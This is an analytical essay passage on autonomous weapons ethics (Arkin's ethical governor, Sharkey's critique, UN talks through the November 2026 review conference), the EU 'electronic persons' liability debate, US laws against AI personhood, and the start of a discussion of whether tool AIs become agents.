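Anderson and Waxman's hope that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war drew on the work of Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who did research for the US Army. Arkin was disturbed by a military survey of American troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He pointed out that a robot has no anger or fear and can hold its fire where a soldier would shoot first to stay alive. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he proposed software he called an ethical governor, named after the governor that stops a steam engine from running too fast.

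The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It receives the proposed attack, the mission orders, and a description of the scene that other software has worked out from the sensors. It also holds a list of constraints, which programmers have derived from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement (a commander's orders about when troops may use force). It then goes through roughly these steps:

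1. It checks the proposal against every prohibition, such as a rule against firing at a hospital. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it.
2. It looks for a human order that requires this attack. If there is none, it blocks the attack even though nothing prohibits it.
3. It compares the available weapons, aiming points and firing positions, and estimates how much harm each combination would do to civilians and their property.
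4. It permits the least harmful combination that would still do the job, provided the expected harm isn't out of proportion to the importance of the target. Otherwise it blocks the attack.

In one of Arkin's simulations, based on an incident in Afghanistan, an unmanned aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The rules forbade attacks there, so the governor blocked one. The simulation had supplied the facts that the people were fighters and the place was a cemetery. On a real battlefield, other systems would have to supply them. If those systems misidentified a family's funeral as a military parade, the governor would apply its rules correctly to the wrong facts, much as the Cruise robotaxi pulled over without detecting the woman underneath it.

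The governor contains prohibitions and checks attacks against them, so it is closer than any known robotaxi to what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent. The design is also sensible in one respect, since the governor can only block attacks, not start them. But it can create danger indirectly, because a commander who trusts it may send the weapon into a town where he would never have sent it otherwise.

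### Sharkey's case that robot warfare is avoidable

Sharkey (2012), a British professor of robotics, wrote the most direct reply. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* ("evitable" means avoidable) called for a worldwide ban on robots that select and kill people by themselves. Sharkey complained that Anderson and Waxman wrote of leading roboticists working to put the principles of the laws of war into software, but cited only Arkin. He said Arkin was not researching how a machine could recognise a civilian, but only expected that machines would be able to do so one day.

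The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish active fighters from civilians and from fighters who are wounded or have surrendered. Sharkey's example of a weapon that can't do this is the Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives on the radar if it isn't friendly. The Harpy can't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school. This example seems to conflict with his statement that a person controlled the fire of every armed robot then in use.

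He gave three reasons why robots in general would fail at distinction. Their sensors might detect that something was human but could reveal little else. Programmers had no definition of a civilian they could turn into code, because the law defines a civilian as someone who isn't a combatant. Robots also lacked the common sense to interpret what was happening on a battlefield.

The law also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sharkey divides this requirement of proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim that do the least damage, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". He writes that if 200 children were in a school near the target, such software might limit the deaths to 50. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all,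 which depends on what the target is worth, how many deaths that could justify, and whether the strike would turn the local population against the army. He thinks an experienced commander who can be held accountable should make this decision. Arkin's third step deals with the easy problem, while his fourth assumes that someone has already expressed the hard one in numbers.

Sharkey's third objection is that a robot can't be held accountable for a massacre, and the commander who sent it could blame the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who bought it, or claim that somebody had tampered with it. Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Anderson and Waxman replied that trials after the event are "just one of many mechanisms" for enforcing the laws of war, and that insisting on them might block machines that would save civilians. Armies do also rely on training, discipline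 and pressure from allies. But most of these methods work because somebody expects to answer for breaking the rules, so they would work less well on a commander who could blame the software.

### Guilt, compassion and the thermostat

Sharkey thought that the words used to describe autonomous weapons helped make them seem acceptable. Arkin had written that robots could be more ethical and more humane than soldiers. Sharkey called such words "linguistic Trojan horses". A reader who accepts that a robot is "humane" will tend to assume it also has mercy and understanding, though nothing in the program corresponds to either. He borrowed a test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who advised programmers to replace a label such as "UNDERSTAND" with "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that the program understood.

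Arkin's model of guilt does badly on this test. It is a single number that rises each time the system registers an ethical violation, and people have to tell the machine about the violations. The weapon can keep firing after a violation until the number passes a fixed maximum. Sharkey suggests "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. He adds that if obeying rules that protect civilians made a robot compassionate, his refrigerator would be compassionate too, because it has never stopped his children from taking food.

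Sharkey's best illustration is a care home whose owner saves money by turning down the heating in winter, which gives elderly residents hypothermia. The authorities make the owner install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The thermostat carries out a moral decision that people made. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, or call it unethical if someone changed the setting. Sharkey uses the case to distinguish using a device ethically from a device being ethical. He also cites a 2012 warning from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that treating unmanned systems as though they could reason about morality distracts from designing good rules of engagement.

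This is a fair criticism of Arkin's vocabulary but not of his main aim. The thermostat does keep the residents warmer than the owner did. Arkin could drop the words "ethical", "humane" and "guilt" and still claim that armies would kill fewer civilians if they used machines with his governor. The question would then be whether the machines could do this, and the thermostat is a poor comparison there because it only has to measure the temperature.

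### What has aged since 2012

Sharkey thought robots might achieve limited visual discrimination, in narrow conditions, within fifty years, but it took far less time. Software now identifies vehicles, weapons and people in video, and some of it runs on cheap drones. His argument about definitions is also dated. Programmers no longer have to define a bicycle, because they can train a system on pictures of bicycles, and in principle they could train one on examples of combatants.

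Sharkey's conclusion has held up better than these reasons for it. What makes someone a lawful target often isn't visible. A farmer guarding his sheep with a rifle may look like a fighter, and a fighter who has given up may look like one who is reloading. Enemies also try to deceive the software, which pedestrians hardly ever do to a robotaxi. Waymo has published its crash figures over hundreds of millions of miles, but no army has published anything comparable about how often its autonomous weapons hit the wrong people. Sharkey also suspected that human-level discrimination might be "computationally intractable". He offered no proof and admitted that an unforeseen discovery could change his mind. AI has advanced so much since then that it would be unwise to base a permanent ban on that suspicion.

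The hard proportionality problem is partly independent of technology, because even perfect sensors couldn't reveal how many civilian lives a bridge is worth. A commander could decide that in advance and give the weapon a limit, just as engineers set a car's priorities before it meets an emergency. But a bridge that is vital in the morning may be useless once the enemy has crossed it, while the value of a pedestrian's life doesn't change from day to day. A limit that a commander set an hour ago may still reflect a real judgement, but one from last month probably doesn't.

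Better software would not resolve the objection about accountability, because it would give commanders no more reason to answer for its mistakes. It also would not resolve the objection that no machine, however accurate, should select a human being to kill. Cordula Droege of the International Committee of the Red Cross calls this a moral line, Qubit reports. People who disagree can point out that nobody considers the individual victims of an artillery barrage either, but they would have to explain why we should extend that practice.

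### Campaigners and the closing window

Opponents of these weapons also say they will soon be unstoppable. In 2015, thousands of researchers warned in an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In November 2026 Droege said that without regulation it would become much harder to bring the weapons under control. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes an Amnesty International official who wanted governments to open negotiations before the weapons "become entrenched in military practice".

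Both supporters and opponents of a ban believe that once one army has these weapons, its rivals will want them. Sharkey, who supports a ban, asked what would restrain a state in danger of losing a war. Anderson and Waxman conclude that a ban is hopeless, whereas campaigners conclude that it is urgent. The campaigners argue that the race becomes unstoppable only if governments fail to act in time, so their prediction is consistent with asking governments to act and doesn't discourage the cooperation that might prevent the race.

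The warning about a closing window has a weakness, because the deadline keeps moving. Sharkey wrote of a closing window in 2012, and campaigners were still describing one 14 years later. The window may be closing slowly. Armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but armies haven't adopted them widely, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. Their claim would be easier to test if campaigners named the point at which they would consider it too late. The warning also risks giving anyone who believes that point has passed a reason to give up on a treaty.

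### The ban on blinding lasers

States have banned a weapon before armies used it widely. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. In 1995 its members added a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing such lasers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The United States changed its policy shortly before the conference that adopted the protocol. The protocol came into force in 1998, and blinding lasers have not become an ordinary weapon of war.

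The protocol banning blinding laser weapons counts against any general claim that armies will adopt whatever engineers can build, but it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons. It is narrow, since armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle, and it does not cover blindness caused as a side effect of these uses. Armies gave up little by accepting it because they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. Blindness from a laser is also a recognisable injury, so a state that cheated would leave evidence.

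Autonomy is a way of operating many weapons, not a type of weapon or injury. A software update might turn a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous one that looks the same and does the same damage. Autonomy may also be worth much more to an army than a blinding laser. The protocol gives more reason to hope for a limited agreement, such as one against weapons that target people, than for a ban on all autonomy.

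### Talks in Geneva, votes in New York

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention since 2014. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. The members then set up a formal group of governmental experts, which agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019 but not on new law. ICRC (2021), the Red Cross's closing statement to that year's review conference, called the conference's decisions "missed opportunities".

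In 2023 the members asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group could write down what an agreement might contain, but not say whether it would be binding. It met for ten days a year and finished in September 2026.

The resulting text covers the definition of the weapons, the laws of war that apply to them, control and human judgement, ways of reducing risk, and accountability. Most delegations praised it at the preparatory meeting a week later, according to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil, however, said that the text had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and that its language on prohibitions had become weaker. Austria blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations. According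 to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, the United States and Russia removed a requirement for a person to check AI-selected targets before a strike.

Meanwhile, supporters of new rules turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly votes a few weeks later.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution asked for |
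|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | The same |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the "elements", with a view to negotiations |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | The same |
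| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The 2023 and 2024 figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The 2025 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The last row comes from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

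Support for the resolutions stayed roughly level as they went from requesting a report to calling for negotiations, but the opposition changed more. None of the resolutions is binding. In the 2023 committee vote, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, while the United States neither voted against nor abstained. In October 2026, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. China abstained both times. Because the resolutions asked for different things, a government's change of vote does not necessarily mean its position changed.

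### What human control requires

Nearly every government in these talks says that people should keep control of weapons, but they disagree about what that means. Military writers speak of a person "in the loop", who must approve each attack, or "on the loop", who watches the weapon and can stop it. Neither arrangement guarantees much control. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed this account of the system's use. If the officers were right, a person approved every strike but had hardly any time to judge it.

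A person can also exercise control before the attack, by limiting what kinds of target the weapon may hit, where and for how long. An operator who releases a weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea may have more control than one who approves a new name every 20 seconds. In line with this, the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't predict, and restricting the rest.

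American policy leaves more room for autonomous weapons. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before development starts and again before troops receive them. The directive is a real safeguard, but the US government can revise it without other countries' agreement.

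The limits of American policy became a public issue in early 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose Claude models it was using. Anthropic refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic went to court. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that countries might come to need autonomous weapons for defence but said that today's AI was too unreliable to run them. His objection will no longer apply if the technology becomes reliable enough, unlike the Red Cross's objection to machines that target people. Anthropic's refusal also can't stop the military from using AI in such weapons while competitors are willing to supply it.

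### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it start negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules within a fairly short time. The Red Cross and campaigners wanted them within a year.

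The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times. In September, its delegate had called the experts' text a great success but said the group needed several more years to work out how existing law applies. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and wanted each state to decide for itself what human control involves.

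Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Delegates spent much of the week negotiating informally behind closed doors. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that the talks ran past the Friday deadline and that delegates lost the main hall to technicians preparing it for the world chess championship.

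Early on Saturday 21 November, they agreed that the expert group should "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The group will recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take, so the text may not become a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said that the path to a binding agreement was "still open", according to A News. The Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't given a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both descriptions are accurate, because the group will now write the instrument instead of listing what it might contain, but any member can still prevent it from becoming law.

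### Whether technology or politics decided the outcome

The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision, and other governments that dislike a treaty can avoid it without voting against it. An anonymous diplomat told AFP during the week that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, suggested that others were sheltering behind Russia and said that "nobody's innocent". The reporting supports him, as Reuters names the United States and Israel as opponents alongside Russia, and RBC-Ukraine, citing the *Guardian*, says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding text.

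The need for consensus explains why this forum produced no treaty, but not why there is no treaty at all, since the 100 or so states that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere. Governments frustrated with the same convention agreed a separate treaty against anti-personnel mines in 1997, little more than a year after Canada invited them to try, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Sharkey recommended this route in 2012, noting that the United States, Russia and China had stayed out of both treaties but that there had been little substantial use of either weapon since.

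That observation is less convincing now. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine, and Ukraine has used them too. Lithuania has left the cluster munitions treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. This is the best evidence for Anderson and Waxman's view that bans fail when states feel threatened. It isn't decisive, because most members have stayed in the treaties and destroyed their stocks, and a rule can save many lives without binding everyone. But it helps explain why even supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hesitate to proceed without the major powers. Singapore, which says it hopes for binding rules eventually, told the September meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons weren't in it. South Africa, which wants negotiations now,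 also warned against moving them to another forum.

Technology affects these decisions, since jamming makes autonomy more valuable and cheap software makes it easier to obtain. But delegates who agreed that the technology was moving fast drew opposite conclusions. In the United Nations transcript, Mexico says the law has to move just as quickly and governments should start negotiating. India says rules must keep pace with the technology, but asks for enough time to continue deliberating. Both countries face the same technology, so it can't explain their disagreement. Their military interests and views of existing law explain it better.

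Anderson and Waxman were right that autonomy would enter weapons gradually and, so far, that the major powers wouldn't accept a ban. Their prediction that a ban would fail if states did adopt one remains untested. Most of the states that could make a ban work oppose it, so the absence of a ban is poor evidence that one couldn't have worked. In September, the American and Russian delegates argued that the law already covers the weapons or that the experts needed more time. They didn't say that the weapons were inevitable. Governments can therefore delay a treaty without claiming that the technology leaves them no choice.

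## The European proposal for electronic persons

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asks the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that could owe damages. The idea rests on a version of the complexity argument. If a machine learns for itself, its makers can't foresee what it will do, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible, which seems to leave only the machine.

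### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with ordinary objects such as candles. If someone uses a candle normally and burns the house down, we hold that person responsible, but if the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible. Matthias thinks both judgements depend on control. The user knows what a candle is supposed to do, and the manufacturer answers for anything else it does.

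A machine that learns doesn't fit this division. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its walk to save power. It learns that galloping uses less battery, gallops around the flat and injures a child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, nor did the parents ask for it. The gallop is also hard to call a malfunction, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Programmers once wrote and could check every instruction, but they can't read what a neural network has learned. Matthias says their role is changing from coder to "creator of software organisms".

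He concludes that society must either give up such machines or face a gap in responsibility, and he calls giving them up "not a realistic option". He argues that simple programs can't handle traffic control or automated medical diagnosis, and that most citizens wouldn't accept leaving such tasks undone. His claim depends on what people want, and they could accept learning machines in hospitals but still refuse to buy a toy that experiments with its gait around children.

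The larger problem is that Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. Blame seems to require some control or foresight, but compensation often doesn't. An employer usually has to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Matthias also writes that statistics about how well learning lifts perform are no help in assigning responsibility. That is plausible for blame, but insurers rely on such statistics. If one robot dog in 1,000 causes a €60,000 injury each year, the expected cost is €60 per dog per year, and an insurer can charge that without knowing which dog will injure someone.

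In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. The same reasoning applies to the dog, because its maker couldn't foresee the gallop but did choose to sell a machine that would try out new ways of moving in people's homes.

### What Parliament asked for

In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law, since Parliament can't formally propose most EU laws. The law firm Dentons notes that the Commission must give reasons if it refuses such a request.

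Parliament's reasons, set out in the recitals, are much like Matthias's. Parliament defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control, and describes this autonomy as "of a purely technological nature". But it also claims that the more autonomous robots are, the less we can regard them as "simple tools" of their makers, owners or users, and it asks whether the law needs a new category for them. The claim about tools is the weak step, because a robot that works without live instructions is still something that a person chose to build and switch on.

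Parliament then claimed in the recitals that traditional rules would not be enough when robots take autonomous decisions, because the rules would not make it possible to identify who should pay. Yet it had just acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners and users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, meaning liable without fault. The gap it described was therefore mainly in fault-based liability.

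Parliament had a better point about the EU's 1985 directive on defective products. The directive required an injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, which is difficult when the product is a learning machine with "a certain degree of unpredictability". But Parliament was wrong to suggest that the directive covered only manufacturing defects. The directive also covered bad designs, because it defined a defective product as one that was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

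Electronic persons appear only in paragraph 59, as the last of six options that Parliament wanted the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider". The other five concern compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who pay into a fund, how to organise the funds, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth is to create, "in the long run", a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

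Much of the resolution, however, supports holding humans responsible. Parliament wrote that, at least for the present, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". It also proposed that the more a robot could learn, the more responsibility its trainer should bear, nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion. The annex lists what the new law should contain, including a register, compulsory insurance and a fund, but leaves out electronic persons.

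### Damages or rights

A robot wouldn't need moral standing to pay damages. A company can own money, appear in court and pay its debts, though nobody thinks it can feel pain. The European Parliament had this kind of legal personality in mind. According to FIAMC's *Robots*, members of Parliament wanted the status considered to clarify responsibility in cases of damage. An earlier draft, quoted in MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status*, gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", but the paragraph Parliament adopted mentions only the obligation to pay.

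The press often overstated the proposal. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?* (2017) reports that British tabloids used the draft, which came out shortly before the Brexit referendum, to make the EU look absurd. The Independent's headline *EU to vote on declaring robots to be 'electronic persons'* presented a request to study an option as a vote on adopting it. Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (2018) covered the critics under a headline about rights that the resolution hadn't proposed. Parliament was partly to blame for the confusion, because it used the word "person" for something whose main purpose is to hold a compensation fund and opened the recitals with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem.

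The critics in that report had signed an open letter to the Commission. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, organised it and wrote in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* that she wanted to "fight against this drift" (Nevejans, 2018). More than 150 experts from 14 countries had signed by April 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018). By June there were 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018).

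The signatories complained of "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They also thought that Parliament understood unpredictability only superficially and had taken its picture of robots from science fiction and sensational news. The complaint about capabilities was fair in 2018 but is weaker now, because AI systems do far more without supervision. The complaint about unpredictability holds up better. RENFORCE Blog reports that two researchers at a 2018 seminar in Utrecht pointed out that the human involvement in a robot's actions could still be traced. Being unable to predict a machine's next move doesn't prevent anyone from finding out who built it and who was using it.

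The signatories' legal arguments were uneven. They warned that a robot with the legal status of a natural person might acquire human rights, but a legislature doesn't have to copy that status. Bayern (2016) explains that personhood in private law, which covers matters such as contracts and property, isn't logically tied to constitutional protections. UP Magazine reports that the signatories also rejected the model of a company, because a company has people who represent and direct it. That objection is better, since it raises the question of who would supply the robot's money and make sure it was safe. They worried most that electronic personality would let manufacturers avoid responsibility.

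### The case for a limited personality

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant developed this worry in a 2017 article. They accept that a legal system could make a robot a person and give it some legal rights and duties but not others, but they object to the likely results. A company could assign its riskiest work to a robot with little money and tell anyone the robot hurts to sue it instead of the company. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay for what the company owes, but they seldom do.

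Their example is the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that tried to support the price of tin. When the price collapsed in 1985, the Council couldn't pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the English courts held that the debts belonged to the Council alone. A robot with an empty account would leave its victims in a similar position. The usual alternatives to payment, such as prison, wouldn't work either, because there is no reason to think that a robot would fear them as a bankrupt person might.

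The best defence of electronic personality is that careful rules could prevent this. In many countries, a claimant can already sue a ship. The court may have the ship arrested in port and sold if nobody pays, so the claimant does not have to trace its owner through a series of shell companies. Someone hurt by a robot might face a similar difficulty if different companies had supplied its body, software, training and maintenance. If the robot had its own fund, the victim could collect from that and leave the companies to argue about who should refill it. The law could set a minimum for the fund and still let victims sue anyone who had been careless.

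This scheme might work well, but its benefits come from the register, the money and the right to claim directly, none of which requires the robot to be a person. People injured by cars in the EU can already claim directly from the insurer, although the car is not a legal person. Legal personality would add more if robots needed to own property or make contracts in their own names. So far, the people and companies that use robots can do both themselves.

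### One injury under three schemes

Suppose a hotel buys Matthias's robot dog to entertain its guests' children. The dog learns to gallop, runs into a girl in the lobby and breaks her leg. Her losses come to €60,000.

If the dog is an electronic person, the family can look it up in the register and claim against it. If its fund started with €50,000 and an earlier accident used up €20,000, the family gets the remaining €30,000. If the hotel and the manufacturer have limited liability because they paid into the fund, the family can't recover the rest from them. But Parliament also wrote that the law shouldn't restrict compensation for an injury merely because a machine caused it. To follow that principle, a legislature would still have to make a human, a company or the public cover whatever the robot's fund couldn't.

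If the operator is strictly liable, the family has to prove only the injury and that the dog caused it. The hotel owes the full €60,000 even if it was careful and did not expect the dog to gallop. It can insure against such claims, and it has a good reason to turn off the learning or keep the dog out of the lobby. The family might still go unpaid if the hotel had no money and no insurance, so legislatures often combine strict liability with compulsory insurance.

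Under product liability, the manufacturer owes the €60,000 if the dog was defective and the defect caused the injury. Under the old directive, the manufacturer could argue that the dog had no defect when it was sold because it learned to gallop later. The family could reply that the design was defective because it let the dog experiment without a safe speed limit. They would probably need an expert and the company's records to prove it. If the dog was as safe as people could expect but the hotel let it run about on a crowded staircase, the claim against the manufacturer would fail and the family would have to sue the hotel.

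| Scheme | Who owes the money | What the family must prove | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic person with a fund | The robot | Injury and cause, if liability is strict | €30,000, unless someone covers the shortfall |
| Strict liability of the operator | The hotel | Injury and cause | €60,000 |
| Product liability | The manufacturer | Injury, defect and the link between them | €60,000 if they prove the defect |

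A larger fund would have paid the family in full, but the robot would still have no reason of its own to avoid another accident. A hotel or manufacturer that has to pay can change how it uses or designs the robot. An electronic person would encourage safety only if its losses fell on someone who could make such changes.

### What the EU did instead

The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 didn't take up electronic personality. In 2019 a group of experts appointed by the Commission concluded that it was unnecessary, because existing people and organisations could and should answer for any harm the machines cause.

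Parliament, with a new membership after the 2019 election, came to agree. In an October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, it wrote that AI systems didn't need legal personality, since the harm they do is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. Operators of other systems would have to show that they weren't at fault. Neither group could escape liability by arguing that the machine had acted autonomously, although in 2017 Parliament had treated autonomy as a reason to consider making machines themselves liable.

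The Commission chose a weaker approach in the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022. The directive would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year.

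The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. Its preamble directly addresses cases like Matthias's robot dog, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

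The directive also makes complexity less of an obstacle for the victim. If a manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The girl's family would have a much better chance against the manufacturer than under the old rules.

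The EU's Machinery Regulation also places safety duties on people. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* compares the regulation with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which have a similar aim but require robots themselves to avoid harming people.

In many countries, a manufacturer can still avoid paying if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The directive also covers only certain losses, mainly injury, property damage and loss of data. In another of Matthias's examples, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. He has lost only money, so the directive wouldn't help him and he would have to rely on national law, which the AI Liability Directive would have made more uniform.

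Liability rules also can't guarantee that there is someone to blame. If the manufacturer and the hotel both took every reasonable precaution, the girl's parents may feel that nobody deserves their anger, and they may be right. Making the machine an electronic person wouldn't change this, because it would pay with money that others had deposited and, as far as anyone can tell, wouldn't understand why. A machine's complexity can make it unfair to blame its makers for a particular accident without making the machine any better able to take the blame.

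### American laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), Idaho passed the first such statute in 2022 and Utah the second in 2024. Both also exclude animals and the natural environment. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states with such laws or bills, including North Dakota. But Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill before passing it in 2023, so the law now only gives a general definition of "person".

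The bills of 2026 had mixed success. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March, but it seems to have gone no further. In June its sponsor, Cody Maynard, hoped to revive some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Tennessee's legislature passed a bill that excludes AI from the legal definition of a natural person, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June.

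Supporters of these laws worry about more than liability. The sponsor of Idaho's statute warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Maynard said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Liebman accuses supporters in Idaho and Utah of using apocryphal stories to create a moral panic. He also cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with company law because a company run by AI would still be a legal person.

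Some of the bills would reach much the same result on liability as the EU. Didonna (2026) reports in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* that a Missouri bill would declare AI systems incapable of bearing fault or liability. That would stop a company from using a robot as a shield in the way Bryson and her co-authors feared.

The Regulatory Review objects that such laws are premature and permanently close the question of AI personhood, though a later legislature could repeal them. The objection is more persuasive against bills like Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which would declare AI systems "nonsentient" as well as barring them from legal personhood. Legislators can decide whether a machine may own a house or owe damages, but they can't settle by a vote whether it feels anything. They also don't need to know that to decide who should pay when someone is injured.

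## Whether AI tools are bound to become autonomous agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using other software, and usually runs on a language model. If a programmer asks an ordinary chatbot about a bug, it suggests a change, which the programmer can make or ignore. A coding agent changes the file itself, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Writers on AI safety call a system that only gives advice a "tool". Some think tools are bound to become agents, because agents get more done and companies will sell more of them.

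Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tools as the safer way to build very capable AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. He said that tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but a tool then displays that action while an agent takes it. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, so he thought they could leave out the action and still have something extraordinarily useful.

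Programmers can turn a tool that only gives advice into an agent. A short program can repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action, carry it out, and return the result to the model. Many early language-model agents worked roughly this way. A company that sells only advice therefore can't guarantee that its customers won't automate acting on it.

### The economic argument

The best-known reply to Karnofsky is the essayist Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He starts from what customers want. People want good directions only so that they can get where they are going.

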